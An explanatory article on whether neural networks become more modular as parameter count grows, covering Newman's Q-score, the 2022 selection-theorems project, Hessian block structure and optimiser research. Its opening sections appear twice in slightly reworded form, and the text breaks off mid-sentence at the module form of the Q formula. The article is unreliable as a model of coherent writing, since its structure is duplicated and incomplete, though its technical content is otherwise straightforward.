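# Does modularity increase with parameter count in neural networks? Newman's Q-score and the evidence

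## What is modularity in a neural network, and where did the question about size come from?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. Biologists apply the term to organs and gene networks, engineers to machines, and network scientists to anything they can draw as points and lines. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind present-day AI, have borrowed both the term and its most common measure, physicist Mark Newman's Q-score. In 2022, a small research group asked whether neural networks become more modular simply by becoming larger, and suggested computing Q on small and large networks to find out.

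A stereo system with separate components is modular. Hundreds of parts are densely wired together inside the amplifier, but only a couple of thin cables connect it to the turntable, so the amplifier and the turntable are separate modules. If the turntable breaks, the owner can trace the fault to it and replace it without opening the amplifier. A cheap radio with everything on one circuit board has no obvious place to divide it into modules.

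People are interested in modular neural networks mostly for their practical benefits. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) points out that a modular network can survive damage to one module, and that its critical points of failure are easy to spot. Biologists value modularity because it makes networks adaptable. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) notes that a network of functional subunits is easier to rewire than an entangled one. In AI safety, people hope modularity will make networks easier to understand. Discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, suggests that the more modular a system is, the more likely it is that people can describe its reasoning in high-level concepts instead of millions of separate numbers.

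### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. Neurons are usually arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input (such as the brightness of each pixel in an image), the last holds the output, and the layers between them are called "hidden".

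Clune and colleagues worked with a network small enough to count by hand. It has eight inputs, which they describe as an eight-pixel retina, then hidden layers of eight, four and two neurons, then a single output. The output should be positive if a certain kind of pattern appears on both the left and the right half of the retina, and negative otherwise. Each neuron *j* computes

*y*ⱼ = tanh(λ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*y*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ))

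where the *y*ᵢ are the outputs of the neurons feeding into it, the *w*ᵢⱼ are the weights on those connections and *b*ⱼ is the bias. The tanh curve squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, and λ, which is 20 here, sets how sharply it switches from one end to the other. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, there are 64 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 106 weights. Adding one bias for each of the 23 nodes gives 129 adjustable numbers.

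Those numbers are the network's parameters, and "size" in the question about modularity means the number of parameters, or parameter count. Parameter counts vary widely. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi's announcement, about 22 billion times as many as the retina network.

Nobody sets parameters by hand, even in small networks, because there are too many combinations to check one by one. Clune and colleagues allowed only five possible values for each of their 129 parameters, which still makes about 10⁹⁰ different networks. Training is a search among the possible networks for one that does its task well, and the procedure that carries out the search is called the optimiser. The optimiser needs a measure of how badly a network is doing, usually the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are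 wrong and low when they are right.

Almost all modern networks are trained by gradient descent. For every parameter, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. In symbols, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes and η sets the step size.

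A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection and doesn't need slopes. It starts with a population of random networks, scores them all, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Clune and colleagues kept 1,000 networks and ran them for 25,000 generations. Each new copy had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection and a 20 per cent chance of losing one, and its existing weights and biases could each move up or down by one step. The training method matters here because the older studies of modularity mostly used genetic algorithms, while today's large networks are trained by gradient descent.

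### Networks as graphs

To score a network for modularity, researchers first turn it into a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. The obvious way to do this is to make each neuron a node and each connection an edge. A node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it. For example, a neuron in the first hidden layer of the fully connected retina network has a degree of 12, because it receives eight connections and sends out four.

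Edges can also have numbers attached, which makes the graph weighted. A road map with distances marked on it is a weighted graph, and so is a neural network if each edge is labeled with the strength of its connection. The degree of a node in a weighted graph is the sum of the numbers on its edges rather than the number of edges.

Q measures how well a graph's nodes have been divided into groups. It is the share of connection weight that falls inside the groups minus the share expected there by chance. For each network, researchers report the Q of the best division they can find.

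### Structure and function

Modularity can also describe what the parts of a network do, not just how they are wired. Béna and Goodman call the wiring property structural modularity, meaning dense connections inside each module and sparse ones between modules. Someone with only the circuit diagram of the stereo could use it to draw a box around the amplifier without knowing what an amplifier does. Functional modularity is the degree to which parts of the network do distinct jobs. Someone could look for it in the stereo without a diagram, by unplugging components one at a time and listening for what stops working. Béna and Goodman borrow several marks of functional modularity from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A functional module carries out one piece of a larger task, responds only to certain kinds of input, and has limited access to information elsewhere in the network. Damage to it should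 leave the other modules working.

In an earlier paper, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network to test whether the two go together. It had two sub-networks of 100 neurons, each densely connected internally and given its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. A sensible way to divide the task is for each half to recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. Béna and Goodman then varied the number of connections between the halves, from one in each direction up to all 10,000, and used three measures to see whether each half had specialised in its own digit.

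Specialisation appeared only when the halves were nearly cut off from each other. For two equal modules, Q can reach at most 0.5. On two of the three measures, specialisation did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49, when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections were present. On the third, it did not rise substantially until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, which many people would take to mean that a network is clearly modular, the functions of the two halves could still be almost completely entangled.

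Their 2025 paper repeats the finding with modules of 25 neurons and reports that specialisation emerged more readily when the two digits varied independently, and when neurons or connections were scarce. These are toy networks, and the experimenters imposed the structure instead of letting training produce it, so the exact thresholds probably do not apply to other networks. I think the basic warning inevitably applies to any study that reports Q alone, because Q measures only how a network is wired and a separate test is needed to show what its parts do.

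## What is modularity in a neural network, and where did the question about size come from?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. Biologists apply the term to organs and gene networks, engineers to machines, and network scientists to anything they can draw as points and lines. People who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, have borrowed both the term and its most common measure, the physicist Mark Newman's Q-score. In 2022 a small research group asked whether neural networks become more modular simply by getting larger, and suggested computing Q on small and large networks to find out.

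A stereo system with separate components is an everyday example of modularity. Hundreds of parts are densely wired together inside the amplifier, but only a couple of thin cables connect it to the turntable. The amplifier and the turntable are each modules. If the turntable breaks, the owner can trace the fault to it and replace it without opening the amplifier. A cheap radio with everything on one circuit board has no such obvious division into modules.

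Interest in modular neural networks comes mostly from practical reasons. Béna and Goodman (2025) point out in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that damage to one module need not bring down the whole network, and that critical points of failure are easy to spot. Biologists are drawn to modularity because it makes networks more adaptable. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) note in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that a network of functional subunits is easier to rewire than an entangled one. In AI safety, people hope modularity will help them understand a system. According to the online forum LessWrong, the more modular the system is, the better their chance of making sense of its reasoning in terms of high-level concepts.

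### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. Neurons usually sit in layers. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the last holds the output. The layers between them are called "hidden".

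Clune and colleagues worked with a network small enough to count by hand. It has eight inputs, which they describe as an eight-pixel retina, then hidden layers of eight, four and two neurons, then a single output. The output should be positive if a certain kind of pattern appears on both the left and the right half of the retina, and negative otherwise. Each neuron *j* computes

*y*ⱼ = tanh(λ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*y*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ))

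where the *y*ᵢ are the outputs of the neurons that feed into it, the *w*ᵢⱼ are the weights on those connections and *b*ⱼ is the bias. The tanh curve squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, and λ, which is 20 here, sets how sharply it switches from one end to the other. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, there are 64 + 32 + 8 + 2 = 106 weights. One bias for each of the 23 nodes brings the total to 129 adjustable numbers.

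Those numbers are the network's parameters, and "size" here means how many there are. Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi's announcement, about 22 billion times as many as the retina network.

Nobody sets parameters by hand, even in small networks. Clune and colleagues allowed only five possible values for each of their network's 129 parameters, and that still makes about 10⁹⁰ different networks, far too many to check one by one. Training is a search through the possible networks for one that does its task well, and the procedure that carries out the search is called the optimiser. It usually looks for parameters that lower the loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong and low when they are right.

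Almost all modern neural networks are trained by gradient descent. This method calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes and η sets the size of the step.

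A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection and needs no slopes. It starts with a population of random networks, scores them all, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the process. Clune and colleagues kept 1,000 networks and ran them for 25,000 generations. Each new copy had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection and a 20 per cent chance of losing one, and its weights and biases could each shift up or down by one step.

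### Networks as graphs

To score a network for modularity, researchers first turn it into a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. The obvious way is to make each neuron a node and each connection an edge. The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet at it. For example, a neuron in the first hidden layer of the fully connected retina network has a degree of 12, because it receives eight connections and sends out four.

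Edges can also have numbers attached, which makes the graph weighted. A road map marked with distances is a weighted graph, and so is a neural network if the number on each edge is the strength of that connection. The degree of a node in a weighted graph is the sum of the numbers on its edges.

Q measures how well a graph's nodes have been divided into groups. It equals the share of connection weight that falls inside the groups minus the share expected there by chance. For a network, researchers report the Q of the best division they can find.

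### Structure and function

All of this concerns wiring. Someone could use the stereo's circuit diagram to draw a box around the amplifier without knowing what an amplifier does. They could also learn what each part does without the diagram, by unplugging parts one at a time and listening for what stops working. Béna and Goodman use the term structural modularity for dense connections inside each module and sparse ones between modules. Functional modularity is the degree to which parts of the network do distinct jobs, and they take several marks of it from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A functional module carries out one piece of a larger task, responds only to certain kinds of input, and has limited access to information elsewhere in the network. Damage to it should leave the other modules working.

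An earlier paper, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), tested whether the division of labour in a network follows its wiring, as one might expect. The network had two densely wired sub-networks of 100 neurons, each of which received its own image of a handwritten digit. The task was to output one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if they differed. The halves could split this work by each recognising its own digit and passing across a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves, from one in each direction up to all 10,000, and used three measures to see whether each half had specialised in its own digit.

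Strong specialisation appeared only when the two modules were nearly disconnected from each other. Q can reach at most 0.5 for two equal modules. On two of the three measures, specialisation did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49, when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections existed. The third measure rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, which Béna and Goodman count as a high degree of structural modularity, there could be little or no specialisation.

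Their 2025 paper repeats the finding with modules of 25 neurons and adds that specialisation emerged more readily when the two digits varied independently and when neurons or connections were scarce. These are toy networks, and the experimenters imposed the structure instead of letting training produce it, so the exact thresholds may well not carry over to other networks. Still, Q measures only how a network is wired, and finding out what its parts do takes a separate test.

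The usual test is ablation, which means disabling some units and seeing which abilities are lost. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability but spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied this standard to networks that had learned eleven simple cognitive tasks. They compared two of these tasks, which share no computation. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger.

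In networks with tanh activation functions, no choice of neurons separated the tasks well. Picking the neurons that seemed most specialised gave a score of 0.00 on the index of double dissociation, because the unintended damage outweighed any selective effect. Saha and colleagues then looked at combinations of neurons. A network's activity at any moment is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and they searched for a rotation of that space that would separate the tasks. Disabling the directions they found, instead of individual neurons, raised the index to 0.37, and allowing stretching as well as rotation raised it to 0.47. So a network can contain functional modules that no grouping of its neurons would reveal. This complicates the use of Q, because the graph it is computed on normally has neurons, or groups of them, as its nodes.

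### The 2022 project

The question about size came out of a broader project, described by Callum McDougall (2022) in *Selection Theorems*, on how to measure modularity and which factors select for it in learned systems. McDougall worked with Lucius Bushnaq and a third member who signs as Avery. They began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, with John Wentworth as their mentor, and later continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Wentworth uses "selection theorem" to mean a result about what kinds of system a selection process, such as evolution or training, tends to produce.

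The group started with Wentworth's question of why evolution produces modular organisms while genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, produce tangled solutions. According to LessWrong's *Modularity*, an index of posts on the subject, he wrote about this in November 2019, and the group published its introduction on 4 April 2022 and a list of ten proposed experiments on 16 June. In the long run, the group hoped that if an AI system kept its goals in a separate module, people might be able to find that module and hold it fixed while the rest of the system went on learning. The group doubted that this particular plan would work and offered it mainly to show why the basic research might matter.

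The group first concentrated on a theory from biology, that modularity evolves when the environment keeps changing one part of the task while the rest stays the same. The introduction mentioned size in passing as a rival explanation. A reader's comment prompted one of the group to explain that if optimisers cannot handle every interaction between parameters once a network has enough parameters, size alone might account for three observations.

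The first was that old neural networks of 10 to 100 parameters, mostly produced by genetic algorithms, were usually not modular unless someone took special steps to make them modular. Clune and colleagues had similarly reported in 2013 that attempts to evolve modular neural networks had failed, except with carefully designed changes of task, mutations strongly biased towards modules, or learning during the network's lifetime.

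The second observation comes from organisms, which have far more interacting parts. They have separate organs, such as the heart and liver, and biologists find the same kind of clustering in metabolic pathways, gene regulation and brains. However, Béna and Goodman mention recent evidence that casts doubt on how modular the brain is, both structurally and functionally.

Modern deep networks were said to be modular sometimes, but the group knew that this third observation was the weakest. Daniel Filan, one of the researchers behind the finding, had told them that repeating the experiments with a different measure turned up no more modularity than chance would produce.

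Even if all three observations hold, the systems they describe differ in many ways besides size. The small networks came from genetic algorithms and the large ones from gradient descent, the tasks were very different, and an organism is not a trained network. The sixth experiment proposed in the June 2022 list was therefore to check whether modularity simply happens more when there are more parameters.

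The group suggested first calculating the modularity score of a simple image-recognition network trained on a very narrow task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The experimenter would then score deeper and deeper networks that solve harder image tasks, using existing trained models for the large ones. This plan changes both task difficulty and network size, so a rise in the score could come from either. A careful version would have to vary them separately.

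For the experiment, the group asked whether a network's size is related to measures of modularity such as Q. They also asked how many modules the best division contains and whether that number increases in larger networks. Q could rise without the number of modules rising if a network kept the same two modules as it grew but the connections between them became sparser. The two are still related, because the maximum possible Q increases with the number of modules. Béna and Goodman note that with *g* modules of equal size, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/*g*, which is 0.5 for two modules and 0.9 for ten.

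## Why might an optimiser produce modules as parameters multiply?

The idea developed in the comments on the group's introductory post, where a reader named Simon wrote that if a task divides into mostly independent parts, a modular system should be easier to evolve. Training *n* networks of size *N*/*n* should take less computation or less data than training one network of size *N*, because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

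The retina network, for example, has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions. If someone could train its left and right halves separately, with about 64 parameters each, each half would have only about 10⁴⁵ candidates. The two searches together would cover about 2 × 10⁴⁵ candidates, a tiny fraction of 10⁹⁰.

Bushnaq replied that a network in training is not in this position, because it still has only one loss, which depends on how all the modules perform together. If module three is doing well and module five is doing terribly, the loss is high, and the optimiser may well make module three worse.

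Suppose a network has to add two handwritten digits, a 3 and a 5, and the loss is the squared error of the sum. One module correctly outputs 3, but the other outputs 9 instead of 5, so the sum is 12 instead of 8. The loss has the same gradient with respect to both outputs, so gradient descent lowers them equally, moving the wrong output from 9 towards 7 and the correct one from 3 towards 1. Training on many pairs of digits reduces this problem, because the second module's output will be too high for some images and too low for others, so the resulting changes to the first module partly cancel.

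McDougall had a different worry about Simon's argument. Training is easier if a designer builds the modules in, but the group wanted to know whether training would produce them unaided. To get around Bushnaq's objection, McDougall suggested that the loss might reward intermediate steps, such as recognising each digit, as well as the final sum. Something similar may happen in biology, where the first eyes probably did little more than detect light but were already useful.

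Bushnaq kept a weaker version of Simon's idea and called it "dead easy to test". In this version, more parameters mean more interactions between them, which makes fine-tuning harder, until the only way to find a good solution is to set many of those interactions to zero.

### What counts as an interaction

A network with *N* parameters has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of parameters. That makes 1,225 pairs for 50 parameters, 8,256 for the retina network and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a network with a billion parameters.

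Two parameters interact if the best value of one depends on the value of the other. If the loss is (*a* − 3)² + (*b* − 5)², they don't interact, and an optimiser can set *a* to 3 whatever the value of *b*. If the loss is (*ab* − 6)², they do. Starting from the solution *a* = 2, *b* = 3, an optimiser that raises *a* to 3 has to lower *b* to 2 to keep the loss at zero. The usual measure of interaction is the mixed second derivative, ∂²L/∂*a*∂*b*, which is how fast the slope for *a* changes as *b* changes. It is zero everywhere in the first example, and 12 at *a* = 2, *b* = 3 in the second.

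The Hessian is the table of all these second derivatives, with one row and one column for each parameter. If parameters interact only within groups, and the table lists each group's parameters together, then all the non-zero entries sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and the matrix is called block-diagonal. In these terms, Bushnaq's hypothesis is that larger networks end training with a Hessian closer to block-diagonal.

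Splitting *N* parameters into *n* equal modules leaves about one in *n* pairs of parameters inside a module, so a billion parameters in ten modules still have 5 × 10¹⁶ pairs that could interact within modules. To keep the number of interactions per parameter from growing, modules would have to stay roughly the same size as the network grows, so their number would have to rise in proportion to *N*. A network that only sharpened the boundary between the same two modules would gain very little.

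If an optimiser produces modules because many parameters are hard to optimise together, the modules should develop during training and be absent from a randomly initialised network. A cruder optimiser should also produce them in smaller networks. Genetic algorithms don't use gradients, so they should have difficulty at smaller sizes than gradient descent does, yet in the group's own observations they produced the tangled networks. The hypothesis can hold only if 100 parameters, with 4,950 pairs, are still few enough for a genetic algorithm to optimise without modules.

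A network can also have cleanly separated wiring, which is what Q measures, without a cleanly separated Hessian. In the digit-adding network, the two readers' parameters would interact even if the readers had no connection to each other, because the loss depends on the sum of their outputs. If *u* is a parameter of one reader, *w* a parameter of the other, and *f* and *g* are their outputs, the mixed derivative of the squared error on a single pair of images is 2*f*′(*u*)*g*′(*w*). This may average to zero over many pairs, but that isn't guaranteed.

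### Does the optimiser have to handle every pair?

Gradient descent gets its slopes from backpropagation, without going through the pairs. Backpropagation runs the network once, then works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, calculating how much each neuron's output contributed to the error. The slope for a weight is the activity of the neuron that feeds it multiplied by the error signal at the neuron it feeds. Running an ordinary network with a billion parameters on one input takes about two billion additions and multiplications, and the backward pass takes about four billion more. The total is roughly a hundred-millionth of the number of pairs.

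Bushnaq's hypothesis doesn't need the optimiser to list the pairs, though. Each slope is accurate only while the other parameters stay put, and gradient descent moves all of them at once. A step of size η changes the loss by approximately

−η‖∇L‖² + ½η²(∇L)ᵀH∇L

where H is the Hessian. The first term is the expected improvement. The second contains every pairwise interaction, and if it is large and positive, it can wipe out the improvement. The optimiser can always make the second term negligible by taking smaller steps, so strong interactions make training slower rather than impossible.

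For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the slowdown depends on the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. In 2022 the group guessed that this ratio might grow somewhere between √*N* and *N* for a typical network, and asked readers to help work it out. Such growth would still slow optimisation, but far less than the exponential growth in Simon's argument.

Work on Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, supports the premise better. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, based on that parameter's recent slopes, and ignores interactions between parameters. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, tested Adam on artificial problems with different Hessians and found that its step sizes helped more as the Hessian came closer to diagonal. On problems where every parameter interacted with every other at random, Adam did worse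 than plain gradient descent. Zhang also proved that on a block-diagonal problem, Adam's speed depends on the largest condition number of any single block, multiplied by a constant that varies with the starting point, rather than on the condition number of the full Hessian. In a simulated example with very different blocks, this made Adam about five times faster.

So at least one important optimiser works better when interactions are weak, but this does not show that the optimiser weakens them.

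#### Why more parameters can make training easier

The main objection to the hypothesis is that adding parameters often helps gradient descent. Suppose a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs has to match 1,000 numbers. With 1,000 parameters, there is normally exactly one perfect solution. With 10,000, the perfect solutions fill a space of 9,000 dimensions, and one is fairly close to almost any starting point. Simon was right that the number of possible networks grows exponentially, but the number of good ones can too.

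Very wide networks are an extreme case. In a common theoretical set-up, the contributions of a layer's *m* neurons are added up and divided by √*m*, and the weights start at about 1. If every weight moves by a small amount δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by about √*m* × δ. To change the output by 1, each weight has to move by only about 1/√*m*, which is 1 per cent of its starting size for a layer of 10,000 neurons. Theorists call this lazy training, in which gradient descent can fit the training data perfectly while leaving almost all the random starting weights nearly unchanged.

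Lazy training is a counterexample to the claim that a large network can reach a good solution only by removing interactions. It also implies that modularity would fall as networks get wider, because their weights would reflect less of what they had learned and their modularity scores would move closer to that of a random network.

There are two decent replies. First, whether a wide network is lazy depends on the set-up. Its weights can change a great deal if the output layer starts with smaller weights or if step sizes grow suitably with width, and today's language models clearly learn much more than a lazy network could. Second, whether parameters are spare depends on the task. The group pointed out that organisms could never have enough parameters to fit all the information that reaches them, and language models typically train on more words than they have parameters. However, this second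 reply changes the hypothesis. If the pressure to form modules depends on how hard the task is for a network of a given size, then enlarging the network without changing the task should reduce that pressure.

### What researchers have found in the Hessian

The Hessians of neural networks are close to block-diagonal in some respects. Ronan Collobert noticed this in a small network in 2004, and recent work on language models has revived interest in it. But the blocks don't look much like the modules Bushnaq had in mind.

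Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, computed the full Hessian of a network that sorted images into 100 categories and had one hidden layer of eight neurons. Within each layer, the weights feeding into each neuron formed a block, making 108 blocks in all. The blocks were there before training began. In an experiment with artificial data and 500 categories, they found 508 blocks, which stayed visible throughout training.

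For the output layer, a short calculation explains the pattern. An untrained network gives each of *C* categories a probability *p* of about 1/*C*. The interactions among the weights for one category are proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), while those between the weights for two different categories are proportional to *p*². The ratio of the second to the first is 1/(*C* − 1), or 1/99 for 100 categories. A language model's categories are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so the ratio is tiny.

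Hidden neurons have a similar pattern for a different reason. The interaction between two hidden neurons depends on the products of their outgoing weights, added up over all *C* categories. In an untrained network these products are positive as often as negative, so they largely cancel. Within one neuron, each weight is multiplied by itself, so no product is negative and nothing cancels. Dong and colleagues proved that the typical interaction between neurons, relative to that within a neuron, falls in proportion to 1/√*C*.

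The block structure is poor evidence for the optimiser hypothesis because it comes from the architecture and the number of categories, before the optimiser has done anything. The proof also keeps the number of hidden neurons fixed while the number of categories grows, so it doesn't show what happens in larger hidden layers. Each block belongs to a single neuron. Q is normally computed on a graph whose nodes are neurons, so interactions within a neuron don't show which neurons belong in the same module.

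The pattern can also look cleaner than it is. In the output layer, each category interacts weakly with the *C* − 1 other categories, and each of these interactions is 1/(*C* − 1) as strong as the interaction within the category. Their sum therefore equals the interaction within the category, however many categories there are. As the number of categories grows, the area outside the blocks fades to nothing in a picture of the Hessian, but it still contains half the total weight, which a score that adds up weights, as Q does, would count.

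#### Interactions between layers

Training affects the interactions between layers. Dong and colleagues saw a striped pattern of these interactions in their untrained network, and it disappeared during training. Zhang found the same in a network with four layers of weights, and calculated that in the simpler network the interactions shrink in proportion to the remaining error. Zhang suggests there may be a feedback loop in which weaker interactions speed up training and faster training weakens them further. This is the closest the recent literature comes to what Bushnaq described, but in Zhang's calculation the interactions depend on how well the network fits its data, not on its size.

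*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) looks at size more directly by measuring the share of curvature that lies between layers instead of within them. It uses an approximation to the Hessian that leaves out the part that vanishes with the error. The between-layer share fell slightly during training, but it rose strongly as the networks got deeper and gently as they got wider. This is the opposite of what one would expect if larger networks had weaker interactions.

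Some of the rise with depth is probably arithmetic. A network with two equal layers has half of its Hessian outside the layer blocks, and a network with ten has 90 per cent outside. A layer is also not necessarily a module. If one module handled the left half of the retina from input to output, its parameters would interact strongly across layers. For a fair test, researchers would have to find the groups of parameters that actually interact, compare their separation with that in a random network of the same shape, and repeat this at several sizes.

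There is also evidence that optimisers can ignore many interactions without much harm. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) trained language models of 150 million parameters with a computationally intensive method that takes account of interactions throughout the network. A version that treated each layer separately needed only 1.4 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The interactions between layers may have been weak, or they may have been strong but easy to correct for over many steps.

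Zhang's own optimiser, Adam-mini, simplifies Adam further by replacing its separate step sizes with roughly one for each block of the Hessian. In models from 39 million to 1 billion parameters, it performed about as well as a standard version of Adam. The number of pairs of parameters grows about 650-fold over that range, and neither optimiser tracks any of them.

If anything, engineers are now fitting the optimiser to modules that people had already designed into the network. Language models contain attention heads, units that work in parallel and pick out which earlier words are relevant. Each head has its own block in the Hessian because the heads do their calculations separately. According to Zhang, this is why the developers of Kimi K3 use an optimiser that treats each head separately.

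Most of this work concerns language models and very small networks. The group proposed testing convolutional networks, a design used for image recognition, but Zhang has not checked whether they have the same block structure because a large enough test would take too much computing.

### Other things that could grow along with size

Even if larger networks do turn out to be more modular, the reason might be that they usually have more varied work to do, rather than the optimiser's difficulties. One reader of the group's posts compared the problem to running a chemical plant with a single tank, which may be fine for two products but not for ten that need different acidity and salinity. Bushnaq doubted the intuition that a system can't do many things well at once, because early neural networks often reached a lower loss by mixing everything together than by having a specialised part for each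 job. Bushnaq added that the answer might be different if the network also had to be robust.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, offer a more specific version of the argument to explain why they found largely separate neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel can require logic, an understanding of people's motives and some physics at once. If the same neurons handle all of these, the signals may get mixed up, and an update that improves the model's physics may damage its grasp of motives. Separate groups of neurons would avoid both kinds of interference. Han and colleagues present this as their interpretation and did not test it by varying the amount of interference.

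Training networks of the same size on one task or on many would distinguish this explanation from Bushnaq's. Interference between tasks can produce modules only when there are several tasks, whereas the number of parameter pairs is the same in both cases. The effect of size is harder to predict. A larger network has more room for separate groups of neurons, but separation is also less necessary because tasks are less likely to compete for the same neurons. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation came more readily when neurons were scarce, which suggests that the second effect can outweigh the first.

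Modules may also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that, for tasks made of separate parts, the number of examples a non-modular network needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the task, while a modular network needs the same number however many dimensions there are. For example, there are a million possible sequences of six digits, but a network that reads each position separately has only ten cases to learn for each, or sixty in total.

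This advantage could become very large as tasks grow more complicated. But only networks that are already modular have it, so McDougall's reply to Simon applies here too. Boopathy and colleagues developed a special learning rule to exploit the advantage, and their theory gives no reason to think that ordinary gradient descent would produce the modules.

An earlier simulation shows that an advantage of this kind may not be enough to produce modularity. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh started from the finding that modular networks are less efficient than non-modular ones when small but slightly more efficient when large, which seems to favour the size hypothesis. When Tosh then let the networks' wiring evolve, the large ones did not become modular.

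Broad minima are a more promising candidate, because their effect should grow with parameter count even when the task stays the same. A minimum is a point where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby, and it is broad if the parameters can move a fair distance before the loss rises much. The group theorised that modular solutions tend to be broader, and said that early experiments with the retina task seemed to support this. A broad minimum takes up more of the space of possible networks, so a search is more likely to land in it. If a modular solution were 1 per cent wider in every direction, it would take up 3.6 times as much space in a network with 129 parameters, and about 10⁴³ times as much in one with 10,000. Real minima are not wider by the same amount in every direction, and gradient descent doesn't pick solutions in proportion to their volume, so these figures only illustrate how strongly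 network size could matter.

Another reader suggested noise as a cause of modularity. If small random disturbances affect every part of a network, dividing the work among modules might keep an error in one place from spreading. The group proposed testing a related idea by adding fresh random noise to the images and labels each time the network processed them, so that it could not memorise them. A larger network can more easily memorise the noise in a fixed training set, so this pressure towards modularity would probably weaken with size unless the data grew too.

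Finally, modules can form because parts interact mainly with their neighbours. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* paper by Khona, Chandra and Fiete, *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, as evidence that a system can become modular even if its components are not. The "gradients" in the title are properties that change gradually across space, such as across a piece of brain tissue, not the gradients used in gradient descent. Local interaction may be important in biology, where long connections take more resources than short ones. In a standard fully connected layer, neurons have no positions, so no connection is longer than another. Bushnaq accepted that the locality of physics was one reason for modularity, but argued that it could not be the only one, since networks on computers are sometimes modular without it.

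## How is Newman's Q-score computed?

To test any of these explanations, researchers need a number for how modular a network is. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, needed one to tell which of their algorithm's divisions of a network was best and whether it was any good. The algorithm split a network into smaller and smaller groups by removing one edge at a time, and it always produced some division, even of a random network with no real groups.

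Q takes the share of edges that fall inside the groups and subtracts the share expected there by chance. Without the subtraction, putting every node into one group would give a perfect score.

### The formula

Q can be a sum over pairs of nodes or a sum over modules. The pair version, as Leicht and Newman (2007) give it in *Community structure in directed networks*, is

*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σᵢⱼ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*)

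where the sum covers only pairs of nodes in the same module. Here *m* is the number of edges in the graph, *k*ᵢ is the degree of node *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins *i* and *j* and 0 if not. The sum takes each pair in both orders, so every edge counts twice, and dividing by 2*m* turns the total into a share.

The term *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m* is the number of edges expected between *i* and *j* by chance under the configuration model, which randomises a graph without changing the degree of any node. The model cuts every edge in half, leaving 2*m* loose ends, *k*ᵢ of them at node *i*, and then joins the ends in random pairs. Each end at *i* has a chance of about *k*ⱼ/2*m* of joining an end at *j*, so the expected number of edges between the two nodes is about *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*. (The exact denominator is 2*m* − 1, because an end cannot join itself, but the difference matters only in tiny graphs.) Two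 ends at the same node can also join, which is why the sum also pairs each node with itself.

The random graph keeps each node's degree, so Q accounts for how many connections each node has. Two neurons with many connections are quite likely to be connected by chance, so an edge between them adds less to Q than an edge between two neurons with few connections.

The module version, which is closer to what Newman and Girvan originally wrote, is

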